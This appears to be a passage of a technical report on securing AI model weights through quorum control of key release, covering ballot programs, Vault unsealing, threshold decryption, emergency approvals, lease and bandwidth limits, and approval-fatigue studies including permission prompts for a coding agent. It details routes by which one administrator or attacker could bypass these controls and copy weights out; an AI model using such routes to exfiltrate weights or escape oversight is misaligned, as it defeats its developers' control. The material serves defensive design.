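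A 24-hour wait is easy to accept for inference software that changes monthly, but much harder to accept for training code. If a bug stops the example training cluster and the fix has to wait 24 hours, the developer loses about 393,000 GPU-hours. Training fixes probably need a second reviewer but no fixed delay, with the wait kept for changes to the voting rules and the key service's own code.

Ballots written as programs can save members time, but they can also contain mistakes. One of Microsoft's sample ballots accepts a proposal that extends a machine's certificate by up to a year. It checks only the first action in the proposal, but a proposal can contain several. A member who reused that ballot without reading the whole proposal could approve a harmless certificate extension followed by the admission of a malicious program. Microsoft also supplies a template for a stricter ballot, which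 checks that the number of actions and their arguments match what the member expected.

Someone could take a proposal that a member signed for a test service and submit it to the production service. To prevent this, Microsoft suggests that each proposal name the service it is meant for, and a constitution can reject any proposal that does not.

The members also have to control the software of the key service itself. If their vote covered only the GPU servers, an administrator could add an altered copy of the key service that ignores the release policy. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* lists ready-made actions that control which machines may join the CCF service by adding a trusted measurement or container policy. A key service needs a further, custom action for the GPU servers that request keys. On Azure, members can also vote to trust an issuer of virtual-machine images, which can then sign a new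 image without another vote.

### Recording a change without voting on it

Microsoft has also described a key service that relies on a public record, as part of its plan to protect the prompts that customers send to models on Azure (Russinovich, 2024, *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*). The keys decrypt prompts, not weights, but somebody still has to control the release policy.

Service administrators may change the policy, and the key service records every change in a ledger that outside auditors can copy and check. To get a key, a machine must also present a receipt showing that the ledger contains its system image and the policy for the programs it may run. Administrators therefore can't use a secret policy or secret software, but Russinovich does not describe a vote that could block a bad change.

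His reason is that some security fixes are urgent, and Microsoft cannot wait for every customer to approve each one. That is convincing for a service that many customers share, but a developer protecting its own weights would need approval from two or three employees, who can usually answer within hours.

A public record also protects prompts better than weights. A customer's software can check the evidence from the key service before encrypting a prompt, and refuse to continue if something is missing. The weights are already in storage when an administrator changes the policy, so nobody gets the same chance to refuse. If the administrator admits a malicious program, that program can send out a two-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit link in under half an hour. An auditor who reads the ledger the next morning learns whose account made the change. This may deter an employee, but it does little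 to deter an attacker with a stolen account.

### What voters know about a hash

Quorum members may not know what a program does when they vote to admit it. Intel's TDX reports measurements as SHA-384 hashes, and nobody can tell from a hash whether the program leaks weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, which let voters check the hash against source code they have read.

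CCF's ballots suit this well. Each voter's own build machine could compile the source that the voter has read and write a ballot that returns yes only if the proposal contains the resulting hash.

Russinovich concedes that Microsoft cannot always offer source code that outsiders can check, because some OpenAI models use proprietary inference code. This is less of an obstacle inside the company that owns the code, because its staff can read it. They may still depend on a supplier's closed firmware or libraries.

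If a build is not reproducible, a signed record from an attested build machine can link the source to the finished program. In *Transparency has value*, deeglaze argues that publishing the source code and a container with the build tools can make this link trustworthy without reproducibility. Voters must then trust the build environment, so the quorum should also control changes to it.

Russinovich's fallback is to rely on the confinement around the program, such as limits on its network and disk access. The members then approve the confinement without knowing exactly what runs inside it, as they do with the confined environment for research jobs.

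### Key shares that people enter at start-up

A vote on the policy does not help if an administrator can use the root key directly. With the root key and the encrypted data key, they can decrypt the weights without sending a request that the policy covers. Some developers therefore require several people to unlock the root key.

HashiCorp's Vault, for example, stores keys and other secrets. *Seal/Unseal* explains that Vault starts in a sealed state, in which it can reach its stored data but cannot read it. An unseal key decrypts Vault's root key, the root key decrypts an encryption key, and the encryption key decrypts the stored secrets. A developer could keep the data keys for its weights among those secrets.

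By default, Vault splits the unseal key into shares with Shamir's Secret Sharing, which lets a set number of shares rebuild the key. With a threshold of three out of five, three officers each enter a share, possibly from different computers. Vault then rebuilds the unseal key, decrypts the root key and starts answering requests. It stays unsealed until someone seals it again, the server restarts or its storage has an unrecoverable error.

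After start-up, the officers take no part in individual key releases. Suppose the developer runs five Vault servers and restarts each once a month for updates. Officers must enter three shares each time a server restarts, which comes to 30 entries over two months. A training cluster whose machines all request the key at every restart makes about 956,000 requests in 54 days, or roughly 32,000 for each entry. An administrator with the right to edit access rules could change them a minute after start-up without approval from any of the five officers.

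The officers' shares protect the stored data. Without three of them, a thief who takes a disk or a backup cannot open it, and an administrator cannot start a second Vault elsewhere from a backup. However, an open Vault keeps the root key in memory, where someone who controls the server may be able to copy it unless the developer runs Vault in a trusted execution environment.

A hardware security module would keep the root key out of that person's reach. Many modules support quorum login, in which several officers each present a smart card or similar device before the module allows certain operations. If that login opens a session for the key service, the service can keep using the module to decrypt data keys until the session closes. An attacker who takes over the key service could not copy the root key, but could use the module to decrypt the data key of every model it protects, which is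 enough to steal the weights.

Quorum login is more useful for rare commands, such as creating, backing up or exporting the root key. Three people can meet for an hour a few times a year to run these commands without delaying any machine.

### An outside key that starts the service automatically

Entering shares is slow, and a Vault server that restarts overnight stays sealed until three officers have entered theirs. HashiCorp recommends automatic unsealing for most users. With this method, Vault uses an outside device or service, such as a hardware security module or a cloud provider's key service, to decrypt the root key at startup. The server can then unseal in seconds without any officers.

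This moves trust to whoever controls the outside key. Suppose that key is in a cloud account where one administrator can grant themselves permission to use it. If that administrator can also copy Vault's stored data, they can decrypt the root key by themselves, whereas opening Vault previously required three of the developer's five officers.

The officers still receive shares under automatic unsealing, but these are shares of a recovery key. Vault requires them for a few operations, such as generating a root token, which gives its holder unrestricted access. HashiCorp warns that recovery keys cannot decrypt the root key. A company could therefore show an auditor that five officers each hold a share, even though Vault unseals without any of them taking part.

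The paid version of HashiCorp Vault can use up to three outside keys, so that Vault still starts if one provider is down. Any one of these keys is enough to start it. If a different administrator controls each key, an attacker needs to compromise only the easiest of the three, whereas a quorum requiring all three administrators would force the attacker to compromise every one.

Adding an outside key can also bypass the officers. HashiCorp's procedure is to edit Vault's configuration, signal the program to reload it, and wait while Vault encrypts its protected values under the new key as well. None of the listed steps requires recovery keys. An administrator who controls the configuration file could presumably add their own key, then copy the stored data and decrypt it elsewhere. A developer using this feature should require a second person for every edit to the file and send an alert whenever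 Vault starts re-encrypting.

The outside key also needs a release policy. The developer can allow only an attested build of the key service to use the outside key, and require a quorum to change that rule. Vault then starts automatically, and no single cloud administrator can unlock its root key by changing a permission.

### Services that hold shares of the key

In threshold decryption, n holders each keep a different share of a key. Any k of them can decrypt a ciphertext together without assembling the whole key, but fewer than k cannot.

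People cannot act on every key release, so services can hold the shares instead. Suppose five services each have a share and three must cooperate. A new GPU server sends its attestation and the number of its signed job authorization to each service. Each service checks the request against its own copy of the release policy and, if it accepts, returns a partial result that only that server can read. The server combines three partial results in protected memory to obtain the data key.

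An attacker who takes over one of the five services gets only one partial result, because the other four still refuse unauthorized requests. The extra checks should not slow a restart much. If 2,048 machines each contact three services and the requests spread evenly, each service handles about 1,230 requests. At 100 checks a second, plus two seconds for the attestation itself, the last machine waits about 14 seconds, compared with 22 seconds for the single key service in the previous section.

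OutLayer, a platform that runs programs for applications and AI agents, already obtains a key from such a network. It protects digital wallets and other secrets, not model weights. OutLayer's *MPC Vaults* explains that it computes every customer's keys from one 32-byte master key. Whenever OutLayer's key program starts, it has to obtain the master from a group of share-holders run on NEAR, a blockchain:

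1. The key program starts in an Intel TDX environment and submits its attestation.
2. A contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain, verifies the attestation before the share-holders release anything.
3. The share-holders jointly compute the master and return it to the key program. None of them assembles it alone.
4. The key program holds the master in protected memory and computes customers' keys by itself until its next restart or update.

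NEAR One (2026), the company that develops the network, says an application can obtain the same key when it runs in a different trusted execution environment. A replacement machine can therefore decrypt data that the original machine encrypted.

OutLayer's share-holders act when the key program starts but do not check each customer's request afterwards. In that respect they resemble Vault's outside key. A serious flaw in the key program would expose every key that depends on the master, however many share-holders had approved the start. A developer who wants share-holders to check every release has to make the GPU servers contact them directly.

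A developer who adopts threshold decryption still needs a quorum over the policy, because people decide which software is acceptable. OutLayer's contract keeps a list of approved versions of the key program, and OutLayer compares the measurements of its ordinary worker machines with an "admin-approved set". If one administrator could edit that set, they could admit a malicious worker without access to any key share.

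OutLayer also lets customers tie a master key to their own contract and take control of it later. The owner starts the process and waits for a period they chose earlier, from one to 30 days (one by default). The contract then removes OutLayer's access, and the owner can compute the master key outside any trusted execution environment. OutLayer describes this as protection for the customer and advises end users to treat the waiting period as their warning. For valuable accounts, it recommends an owner account that needs several signatures.

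A developer who copied this feature for model weights without that precaution would let one account holder obtain the root key after a day's notice. Taking the root key out of the system needs to require at least as many approvers as entering the system does.

### When five share-holders amount to one

The protection in threshold decryption comes from having to compromise several share-holders separately. Suppose three of five services must cooperate and each administrator's account has a 1% chance of being taken over in a given year. With five separate administrators, and assuming the takeovers are independent, the formula used earlier for approvers puts the chance that an attacker gets at least three at about 1 in 100,000. The result changes quickly when one person administers more than one service:

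| Who runs the five services | Accounts an attacker needs | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate administrators | 3 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| One administrator runs two; three others run one each | 2 at best | About 1 in 3,400 |
| One administrator runs three; two others run one each | 1 at best | 1 in 100 |
| One administrator runs all five | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The 1% figure is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. Once one person controls three of the services, the attacker can ignore the other two. Five servers in five buildings protect the key no better than one server if the same administrator can log in to all of them.

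Stronghold, a secrets store from the software company Deckhouse, has the machines of one cluster hold key shares and unseal each other, without an outside key service. This is convenient after a restart, but it does little against a dishonest administrator with full control of the cluster, who can reach enough of the share-holders at once.

Separate administrators can still depend on one person. If all five log in through the company's central account system, whoever runs that system may be able to reset their passwords. If all five services download the release policy from the same place, anyone who can change that file can decide for all of them.

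Shared code creates a similar problem. Five copies of a program contain the same bugs, so a malformed request that causes one to release its share will cause the others to do the same. Writing five independent versions would be expensive, but two might be enough to help. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, protecting against a flaw in any one version requires running each version on at most two services, which takes at least three versions. A developer with only two could require four of the five shares instead, but the system would then tolerate only one failed service rather than two.

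A forged attestation report that carries a genuine chip's signature would probably pass all five checks even if the services run different code, because every service relies on the chip maker. The share-holders can catch some of these forgeries if they compare requests with separately kept inventories of machines.

The NEAR network protects its root key better than five servers in one company would, because several organisations run its nodes. According to NEAR One's *NEAR MPC*, operators could leak the root key only if enough of them colluded to meet the threshold. Operators also can't read the key shares on their own nodes if those nodes run in Intel TDX, and the existing operators have to vote before anyone joins or leaves.

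A list that alinush published names the eight operators, two of which appear to have ties to NEAR, one through NEAR One and the other through Aurora. If the same people controlled both, an attacker would face seven separate parties. The operators would still be fairly independent, although a flaw in software they all share could affect all eight.

### Tying an approval to one operation

People and automated services can also work together on rare operations. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, July 2026) proposes a way to make a quorum's approval valid for exactly one operation. The proposal concerns digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but a developer could apply it to exporting weights or changing the root key.

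Companies that hold such assets often use software that counts approvers' signatures on a transaction and, once there are enough, signs it with a master key inside a hardware security module. An attacker who steals enough approvers' signing keys can meet the quorum. Porechna also points out that the software and the master key together form a single point of failure, and compromising it bypasses the quorum.

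Her design asks for a second proof, called a seal. At set-up the members create two hidden numbers, k₁ and k₂, and each member receives a share of both. The software turns the details of the requested operation into a number, x. The seal is

$$\sigma = k_1x + k_2$$

and no single member can calculate it. A small example uses a quorum of two with k₁ = 3 and k₂ = 10. For an operation with x = 4, the correct seal is 22. Member 1 holds the shares 5 and 15 and calculates 5 × 4 + 15 = 35. Member 2 holds 7 and 20 and calculates 48. A straight line through 35 at position 1 and 48 at position 2 passes through 22 at position 0, which is the seal. Real systems do the same arithmetic with numbers of about 77 digits.

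If someone changes the export's destination after the members approve it, x changes too. With x = 5, the seal would have to be 25, so the approval would fail. Approving an operation reveals the members' shares, so each pair of hidden numbers works only once, but members can prepare many pairs in advance. Porechna estimates that 20 members could prepare 10,000 approvals by sending about 12 megabytes each.

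An attacker now has to steal the shares as well as the signing keys. This helps if members keep the two in different places, but adds little if both are on the same laptop. The protection is also weaker after members approve an operation that never goes through, because the shares they revealed remain usable until the system discards them.

When a hardware module guards a master key, it checks the signatures and the seal before using the key. Someone who can replace the module's checking software could skip both checks, so the design still depends on that device. Porechna has published a demonstration program with tests for two-of-three and three-of-five quorums, but leaves open several questions about renewing shares. She intends the design for rare, high-value operations. For weights, it would be better to have the quorum approve a deployment authorization or an export, which may then cover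 many automatic steps, than a single machine's key request.

### What one administrator can still do

The arrangements leave one dishonest administrator with very different powers. The table assumes that each is the only quorum in the system.

| Where the quorum sits | What one administrator can still do alone | Delay added | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release policy | Use the root key directly, if they can reach it; start approved software on extra machines unless the policy limits the number | None for a restart; minutes to a day for new software | Which software may receive the key |
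| Root key, with people entering shares | Change the release policy once the service is open | None for a GPU server; the key service waits for several people when it restarts | Whether the key service may start |
| Root key, with automatic unsealing | Change the release policy; unlock the root key if they control the outside key and can copy the stored data | Seconds when the key service restarts | A few rare operations |
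| Key shares, with separate administrators | Change the rules of one service, which is too little to release a key | Seconds | Nothing about a single release; each administrator sets one service's rules |
| Key shares, with one administrator | Change the rules of every service and obtain the key | Seconds | Nothing that this administrator cannot override |
| One operation, with a seal | Obtain the key if they control the device that checks the seal | As long as the approvers take | Whether that exact operation goes ahead |

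A quorum is most useful over the policy, because its members can examine the software and refuse it before any machine runs it. People who enter key shares at start-up have to do more work at inconvenient hours, and they learn much less. A developer who can support only one quorum should therefore put it over the policy, and remove as much human access to the root key as possible by other means.

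Splitting the key among services gives the best protection against a single administrator, but it gives people no control over individual releases. Splitting the key makes the key service harder to corrupt, but it does not make the approved software safer.

### A design that combines them

A developer with very valuable weights can use the policy vote to decide what may run, threshold decryption to enforce that decision, and quorum login for the few occasions when people have to handle the key itself.

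For the example clusters, five members from different teams would control the release policy. Two members other than the proposer would approve each new version of the training or inference program, after their own build machines had reproduced its hash. They would also sign the job authorizations. Changes to the membership, the voting rules or the key service's code would need three votes and a one-day wait.

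Five services would each hold one share of the root key, with three shares needed to decrypt a data key. Each service would itself check the members' signatures on the policy. An administrator who altered one service's copy to admit a malicious program would then gain only one share, because the other four services would still reject the program. If the services instead accepted whatever policy a central server sent them, that server's administrator could make all five admit the program at once.

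The services would start automatically, each with its own outside key under a different administrator, so a restart would not need an officer. People would use quorum login to create the shares, back them up or replace a share-holder. A seal like the one Porechna proposes could tie each approval to the exact change.

When spare machines replace a failed group at night, three services accept their requests and the spares get the data key in a few seconds. An administrator who wanted to run a program that copies weights would have to persuade two other members to admit its hash, or take over three services that different people run.

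NEAR One suggests tying key shares more closely to voting, so that the share-holders cannot derive a key until a vote has ended. A developer could use this to prevent anyone from decrypting a new model's weights before the members approve its first deployment. After that vote, the ordinary release policy would have to govern each request.

Most developers will start with existing software. NVIDIA FLARE's *HashiCorp Vault and Trustee KBS Joint Deployment Guide* describes a setup in which Trustee checks machines and Vault, behind it, stores the secrets. Two administrators in this setup could each obtain the data key. The holder of Trustee's administrator key can replace the release policy. A quorum over Trustee would stop this, but a Vault administrator with permission to read the secret could still fetch it without any attestation.

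The developer can start with an inexpensive improvement: put Trustee's administrator key in a hardware module that takes two officers to use, and remove every employee's standing permission to read the data keys in Vault. Next, the developer can add a vote with reproducible builds. Splitting the root key makes sense only after the developer has found several administrators who do not share a manager, a login system or a server that one of them can control.

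## Handling outages, emergencies and withdrawn approvals

The designs described so far work only while the key service is running, enough approvers respond and nobody needs to withdraw an approval. A developer should write down in advance what to do when one of these conditions fails. Otherwise, an engineer whose cluster is sitting idle overnight will be tempted to switch the checks off.

### When the key service stops answering

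In January 2014 a fault in Google's internal key service took down Gmail and several other products. Each team maintained its own settings for the key service, and a scheduled job merged them into one file. The job read an incorrect copy of the settings, produced a truncated file and sent it to key servers worldwide (Kanagala, Möller and colleagues, 2018, *High Availability in the Internal Google Key Management System (KMS)*).

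According to Google's post at the time, which does not name the key service, a system generated the faulty file at 10:55 a.m., and users began to see errors at 11:02. At 11:14, while engineers were still debugging, the same system generated a correct file, and by 11:30 almost everyone had service again. Most users lost access for about 25 minutes, and about 10% of them for up to half an hour longer.

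Google already had many key servers before the Gmail outage, but they all loaded the same bad file. Afterwards, its engineers removed the global control system, rolled out changes gradually and isolated each region from failures in the others. They set a target of serving more than 99.9995% of requests. At steady traffic, that allows about two and a half minutes of complete outage a year. In 2018 they reported no downtime since the Gmail outage.

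A developer can respond to an outage in three ways:

| Response | A machine that needs the key during the outage | An approval withdrawn during the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every release | Waits until the service returns | No new machine gets the key |
| Release from a local cache | Gets the key until the cache's lease ends | A cache that misses the news keeps releasing until its lease ends |
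| Run key services at several sites | Gets the key from another site | Takes effect at each site that receives the news |

Refusing to release the key is the safest response to an outage. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires this, as it does after a failed attestation. The program must stop with an error that identifies the failure for the operator.

On the example training cluster, which restarts 8.6 times a day, a 25-minute outage has about a 14% chance of coinciding with a restart. If it does, the job waits 12.5 minutes on average and loses about 3,400 GPU-hours. A developer can tolerate that once a year. The outage is worse for an inference fleet that needs 800 more machines at the time, because customers notice immediately.

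With leases, an outage can also stop machines that were running normally. Suppose each machine has a one-hour lease and renews it just before it expires, with renewals spread evenly over the hour. The first of the 2,048 machines would lose its key within about two seconds of the outage, and the training job cannot continue without that machine. If machines renew after 30 minutes, each has at least 30 minutes left when the service fails, so the job survives a 25-minute outage.

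If leases extend automatically when machines cannot reach the key service, an attacker could keep the key indefinitely by blocking the connection.

A local cache can supply keys to replacement machines for a while, but it should never grant them a lease that outlasts its own. If a cache with a one-hour lease gives a machine a new one-hour lease just before its own expires, a withdrawal of approval could take nearly two hours to reach that machine.

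Using several sites protects against a power cut or a broken network link, but Google's outage shows that one faulty update can still stop all of them. Engineers should send a new release policy to one site first. Before updating the next site, they can check that an approved machine at the first receives a harmless test key and an unapproved one does not, as in NVIDIA's acceptance tests.

Withdrawals should go to every site at once as signed messages that name the authorization to cancel, because during a gradual rollout an attacker would send requests to whichever site updated last. If an authorization is missing from a new file, the site should reject the file and raise an alarm. Otherwise a truncated file like Google's would cancel every job on the cluster.

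A developer may have to build this redundancy without much help. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, the release does not cover high availability for Trustee, the open-source key broker, and leaves it to the operator.

During an outage, the operators would follow these steps:

1. They pause planned restarts and software updates, so that no machine gives up a key it cannot get back.
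2. They send requests to another site or to the local caches.
3. They undo the latest change to the key service's settings or policy, since that is a likely cause.
4. If the service will not return before the leases end, they save an encrypted checkpoint and stop the training job in good order.
5. When the service returns, they check that it still refuses an unapproved program before they let the cluster use it.

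The key service also has to be able to start by itself. Kanagala and colleagues found that other services had come to depend on theirs to start. If the key service needs the company's login system, and the login system needs a key, neither can start after a power cut. A service that needs officers to enter key shares has a similar problem.

An outage among the approvers does less harm because restarts and surges continue under the authorizations already in force. Only new software, higher limits and exports have to wait. The system should not automatically lower the quorum when nobody answers, because an attacker with one stolen account could then flood the other approvers' phones with calls until the quorum dropped.

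### When a fix cannot wait for the usual approvers

Suppose a researcher reports at two in the morning that a flaw in version 12 of the inference program lets one customer read another's answers. Engineers write a fix within an hour, but the fix changes the program's measurement, so the key service will not release the key to the patched version.

They should first try measures that need no new approval. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to preserve rollback values (the previous version's reference values) when they approve an update. If version 11 does not have the flaw, the fleet can return to it at once. Engineers may also be able to block the attack at the firewall or turn off the affected feature.

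If none of that works, an emergency procedure could run like this:

1. An engineer submits the fix through the normal build system and states why it cannot wait.
2. One on-call approver, who did not write the fix, reads the change and signs. Normally two would have to sign.
3. The authorization covers that one measurement, one model and one site, with 300 machines instead of 1,020. It does not permit exports.
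4. Before the first release, the key service alerts all five approvers and a security team that does not run the key service. Any of them can cancel the authorization alone.
5. The authorization expires after 12 hours, and nobody can renew it by the emergency route.
6. The next day, two ordinary approvers review the code and the reason for the hurry. If they do not approve the fix, the machines stop when the authorization expires.

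The alert has to come from the key service because an attacker with a stolen approver's account would not send one.

The smaller quorum helps most at night. If each of the five approvers has a 20% chance of answering within 15 minutes at night, as assumed earlier, at least two answer in time in 26% of cases and at least one in 67%. A paid on-call rota should do much better than either.

Letting one approver release keys in an emergency also makes an attack easier. If each of the five approvers' accounts has a 1% chance a year of being taken over, an attacker has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting two of them in a year, but about a 1 in 20 chance of getting at least one. An attacker with one account would therefore claim an emergency, and the developer would have to rely on the alert and the emergency release's narrow scope to contain the theft.

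In its control on dual authorization, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when "immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety". An idle training cluster costs money but endangers nobody, so this advice gives little reason to release a key with fewer approvers. It is a much better reason to let one person stop a dangerous model without waiting for a colleague.

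NVIDIA's rule for model owners whose software runs on a customer's servers is stricter than the procedure above. *Operations and Failure Handling* allows the customer's operators to use emergency access to relaunch or replace a protected machine, but never to obtain an unencrypted key. If their repair changes a measured component, key releases stop until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement.

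This makes sense when the person declaring the emergency works for a different company from the model's owner. A developer running its own cluster can reasonably allow a faster approval, but it should keep NVIDIA's ban on giving people the key. An engineer can fix almost any fault by starting approved software, and a key copied to a laptop stays there after the emergency ends.

Beekley (2022), in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, explains that Google automates most changes to live systems but keeps routes for manual changes because automation cannot cover every case, especially during an incident. The risk is that an engineer with manual access could make a mistake or have their account stolen. The same approach would suit a key service. Automating common repairs, such as replacing a machine or returning to an older version, would mean that fewer faults need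 emergency approval.

### How the emergency route becomes the usual one

Engineers have a strong reason to call a problem an emergency, so the faster approval route can become popular even if everyone is honest. If a bug stops the training cluster, a four-hour normal review means about 65,500 lost GPU-hours, compared with about 4,100 for a 15-minute emergency approval.

The example run has about 80 new program versions in 54 days. If 5% of them go through as emergencies, reviewers can examine each of the four carefully the next day. If half do, there is an emergency every 32 hours, and since each authorization lasts 12 hours, the cluster could spend 37% of the run on code that only one approver had read.

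The later reviews also pile up. If each takes two people an hour, 40 of them need 80 person-hours of work. Knowing that the code has already run, reviewers may start approving it in batches or extending the 12-hour limit to avoid stopping a healthy job. Anthropic's 2025 list of planned improvements includes better metrics to ensure that staff resolve exceptions on time. This suggests that overdue exceptions were a practical concern at Anthropic, though it gives no numbers.

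A developer can limit the number of emergency approvals, for example to four per run, after which the full quorum has to approve every fix. If a genuine fifth emergency occurred, the engineers could still return to an older version or stop the job. The developer should also make normal approval faster, for example by having reviewers on duty during the hours when researchers release most of their changes. Frequent emergency approvals are also a warning sign of problems with the approval system as a whole.

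### What withdrawing an approval stops

A single approver should be able to withdraw an approval, but restoring it should require the full quorum. A malicious approver could use this power to interrupt the service but not to obtain the weights. NVIDIA asks that an emergency stop of key releases have documented authority, an audit record and a recovery procedure, so the developer should decide beforehand who may order a stop and how to resume service.

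Suppose the security team withdraws a deployment authorization at 2:00 a.m., and keys have one-hour leases:

1. **New releases.** The key service refuses new requests and renewals within seconds, at every site that has received the withdrawal.
2. **Local caches.** A connected cache also stops within seconds. One that has lost its connection can continue until its own lease ends, at 3:00 at the latest.
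3. **Machines that hold the key.** A machine that renewed at 1:59 can use its key until 2:59. Its program then has to erase the key.
4. **Machines that hold decrypted weights.** These no longer need the key, so erasing it does not stop them. The program also has to erase the weights and shut down. If an attacker controls the program, it will do neither, and someone has to cut the machine's network connection and switch it off.
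5. **Copies that have already left.** Withdrawal does nothing about these. Re-encrypting the files under a new key and deleting the old ones still helps if an attacker has the key but has not yet copied the encrypted files.

In designs without leases, a server can keep running for longer after approval is withdrawn. In NVIDIA's published sequence, a machine receives the key once, before the inference service starts, and no later step repeats the check. The matching acceptance test disables a model's key and confirms that decryption fails during start-up. A system could pass that test even if a server that had started the day before kept answering customers for weeks.

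A developer can also use network equipment to enforce a lease from outside the program. The key service would regularly send the equipment a list of machines with valid leases, and the equipment would block all others. A compromised program that ignored the end of its lease would then lose the connection it was using to send the weights.

### Setting the lease and the outbound limit together

Whether a one-hour lease is short enough depends on how fast an attacker can copy the weights out. Copying one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, but about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. These times are for an attacker who uses the whole connection. The lease limits copying only if the network blocks the machine when the lease ends.

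| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 TB | Copied during a one-hour lease | Time left to notice and withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 4.5 complete copies | None |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 45% of the model | 1.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 4.5% of the model | 21 hours |

At 10 gigabits a second, the attacker would finish copying the weights long before the lease ended, even if someone withdrew the approval as soon as the copying began. Shortening the lease to ten minutes would leave the staff about three minutes to notice the theft and act, while at 100 megabits a second they would have most of a day.

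The limit has to apply to the whole cluster, because 1,000 inference machines that may each send 100 megabits a second can together send a terabyte in 80 seconds.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce such a limit at the edge of the isolated network that holds the weights, so that it works even if nobody detects the theft. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which fits well with approving each export separately. In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and expected to lower them until copying the weights undetected became very difficult, but it did not publish a rate.

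The method works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave. Text takes up little space, at about four bytes per token, so 100 megabits a second carries roughly three million tokens a second before network overhead. A service that produces video would need far more bandwidth, and Thiergart and colleagues say its developer would need other controls.

An attacker can also shrink the weights. Rounding 16-bit numbers to four bits reduces a terabyte to 250 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality, and cuts the copying time at 100 megabits a second from 22 hours to 5.6. An attacker could instead copy the full model over nine days at a tenth of the limit, so the developer needs to watch daily totals as well as speed.

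The lease and the outbound limit together have to satisfy one condition:

time to notice + time to withdraw + lease < size of the smallest useful copy ÷ outbound limit

If a theft might go unnoticed for eight hours overnight, the staff need an hour to decide, and the lease lasts one hour, a thief could have ten hours to copy the weights. To keep a 250-gigabyte copy from leaving in that time, the developer has to hold the cluster's outbound traffic below about 55 megabits per second. With a 24-hour lease, the limit would fall to about 17 megabits per second.

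Cutting the lease from an hour to five minutes would raise the permitted rate only from 55 to 61 megabits a second. It would also make the cluster much more vulnerable to key service outages. If machines renew halfway through a five-minute lease, their leases could expire after two and a half minutes without the service, so an outage like Google's in 2014 would stop all of them.

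## Testing whether human approval still decides anything

Control over a key service is nominal when the rules still require human approval but approval no longer changes which keys the service releases. This can happen even if the service has leases, machine limits and a quorum over its policy.

A developer can test whether human approval still decides anything by picking a period, such as the 54-day training run, and asking whether any key release would have gone differently if the approvers had been absent or had clicked yes every time.

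"Absent" must mean absent from the start, so that nobody ever signed the authorizations. If the machines would still have received their keys, the fault is in the system. One example is a Vault that unseals itself, because it starts and releases secrets without the officers who hold its recovery shares.

Comparing the approvers' decisions with "yes every time" tests whether the approvers change any outcomes. Every request they refused or narrowed counts as a difference, and so does any request an engineer withdrew after an approver asked about it.

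The test can't measure deterrence. An engineer may never submit a malicious program because he knows two colleagues will read it, and the record will then contain no refusals. So a period without any differences doesn't prove that human control exists only in name. But it gives the developer no evidence that approval works, which the developer can get by submitting faulty requests on purpose.

The studies below cover AI coding agents' requests for permission, code review, drug alerts, and double checks in hospitals and laboratories. None measured people approving key releases, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to a key service. The studies do help predict which designs will fail.

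### Too many requests

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and, in its manual mode, asks the user before it runs a command. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use it and, in each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

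A quorum would not make up for this much inattention. If two approvers each independently miss 86.4% of bad requests, together they still let about 75% through.

Anthropic ran the study to justify replacing these prompts with an automated reviewer. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Someone who approves two deployments a month for a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars should do much better. The result counts mainly against designs that ask people to approve every machine or restart.

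Anthropic's usage data show a similar pattern. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and describe the whole job, much as a signed job authorization does. Users also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how often they caught a danger.

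Repetition may do more harm than a heavy workload. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million software reminders shown to 112 clinicians, such as a notice that a patient was due a vaccine. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

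These are correlations, and sicker patients trigger more reminders. Still, they suggest that a developer gains more by avoiding repeated requests than by reducing the approvers' other work. The 30-day renewal of a deployment authorization is a repeated request, so it should open with whatever has changed since the last one, such as a higher machine limit.

Approving a new version of a program is closer to ordinary code review, where the evidence is milder. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell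 over the period.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, so the agents may simply have improved. Most reviews still did not end in approval, so the shift toward approval was only partial. They suggest rotating the reviewers and having a second person look at any long run of approvals by one reviewer, both of which take little effort.

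An attacker can flood approvers with requests. With a stolen password, for example, an attacker can send login prompts to the account's owner until the owner accepts one to make them stop. A key service can defend against a similar attack by limiting how often each requester can ask for a key, and by alerting the security team when someone asks again after a refusal.

If an approver has signed ten similar requests, the key service should not offer to turn them into a standing approval, because the last few signatures may only show that the approver was tired. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about AI agents' permission requests, and they warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

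### Requests that approvers cannot judge

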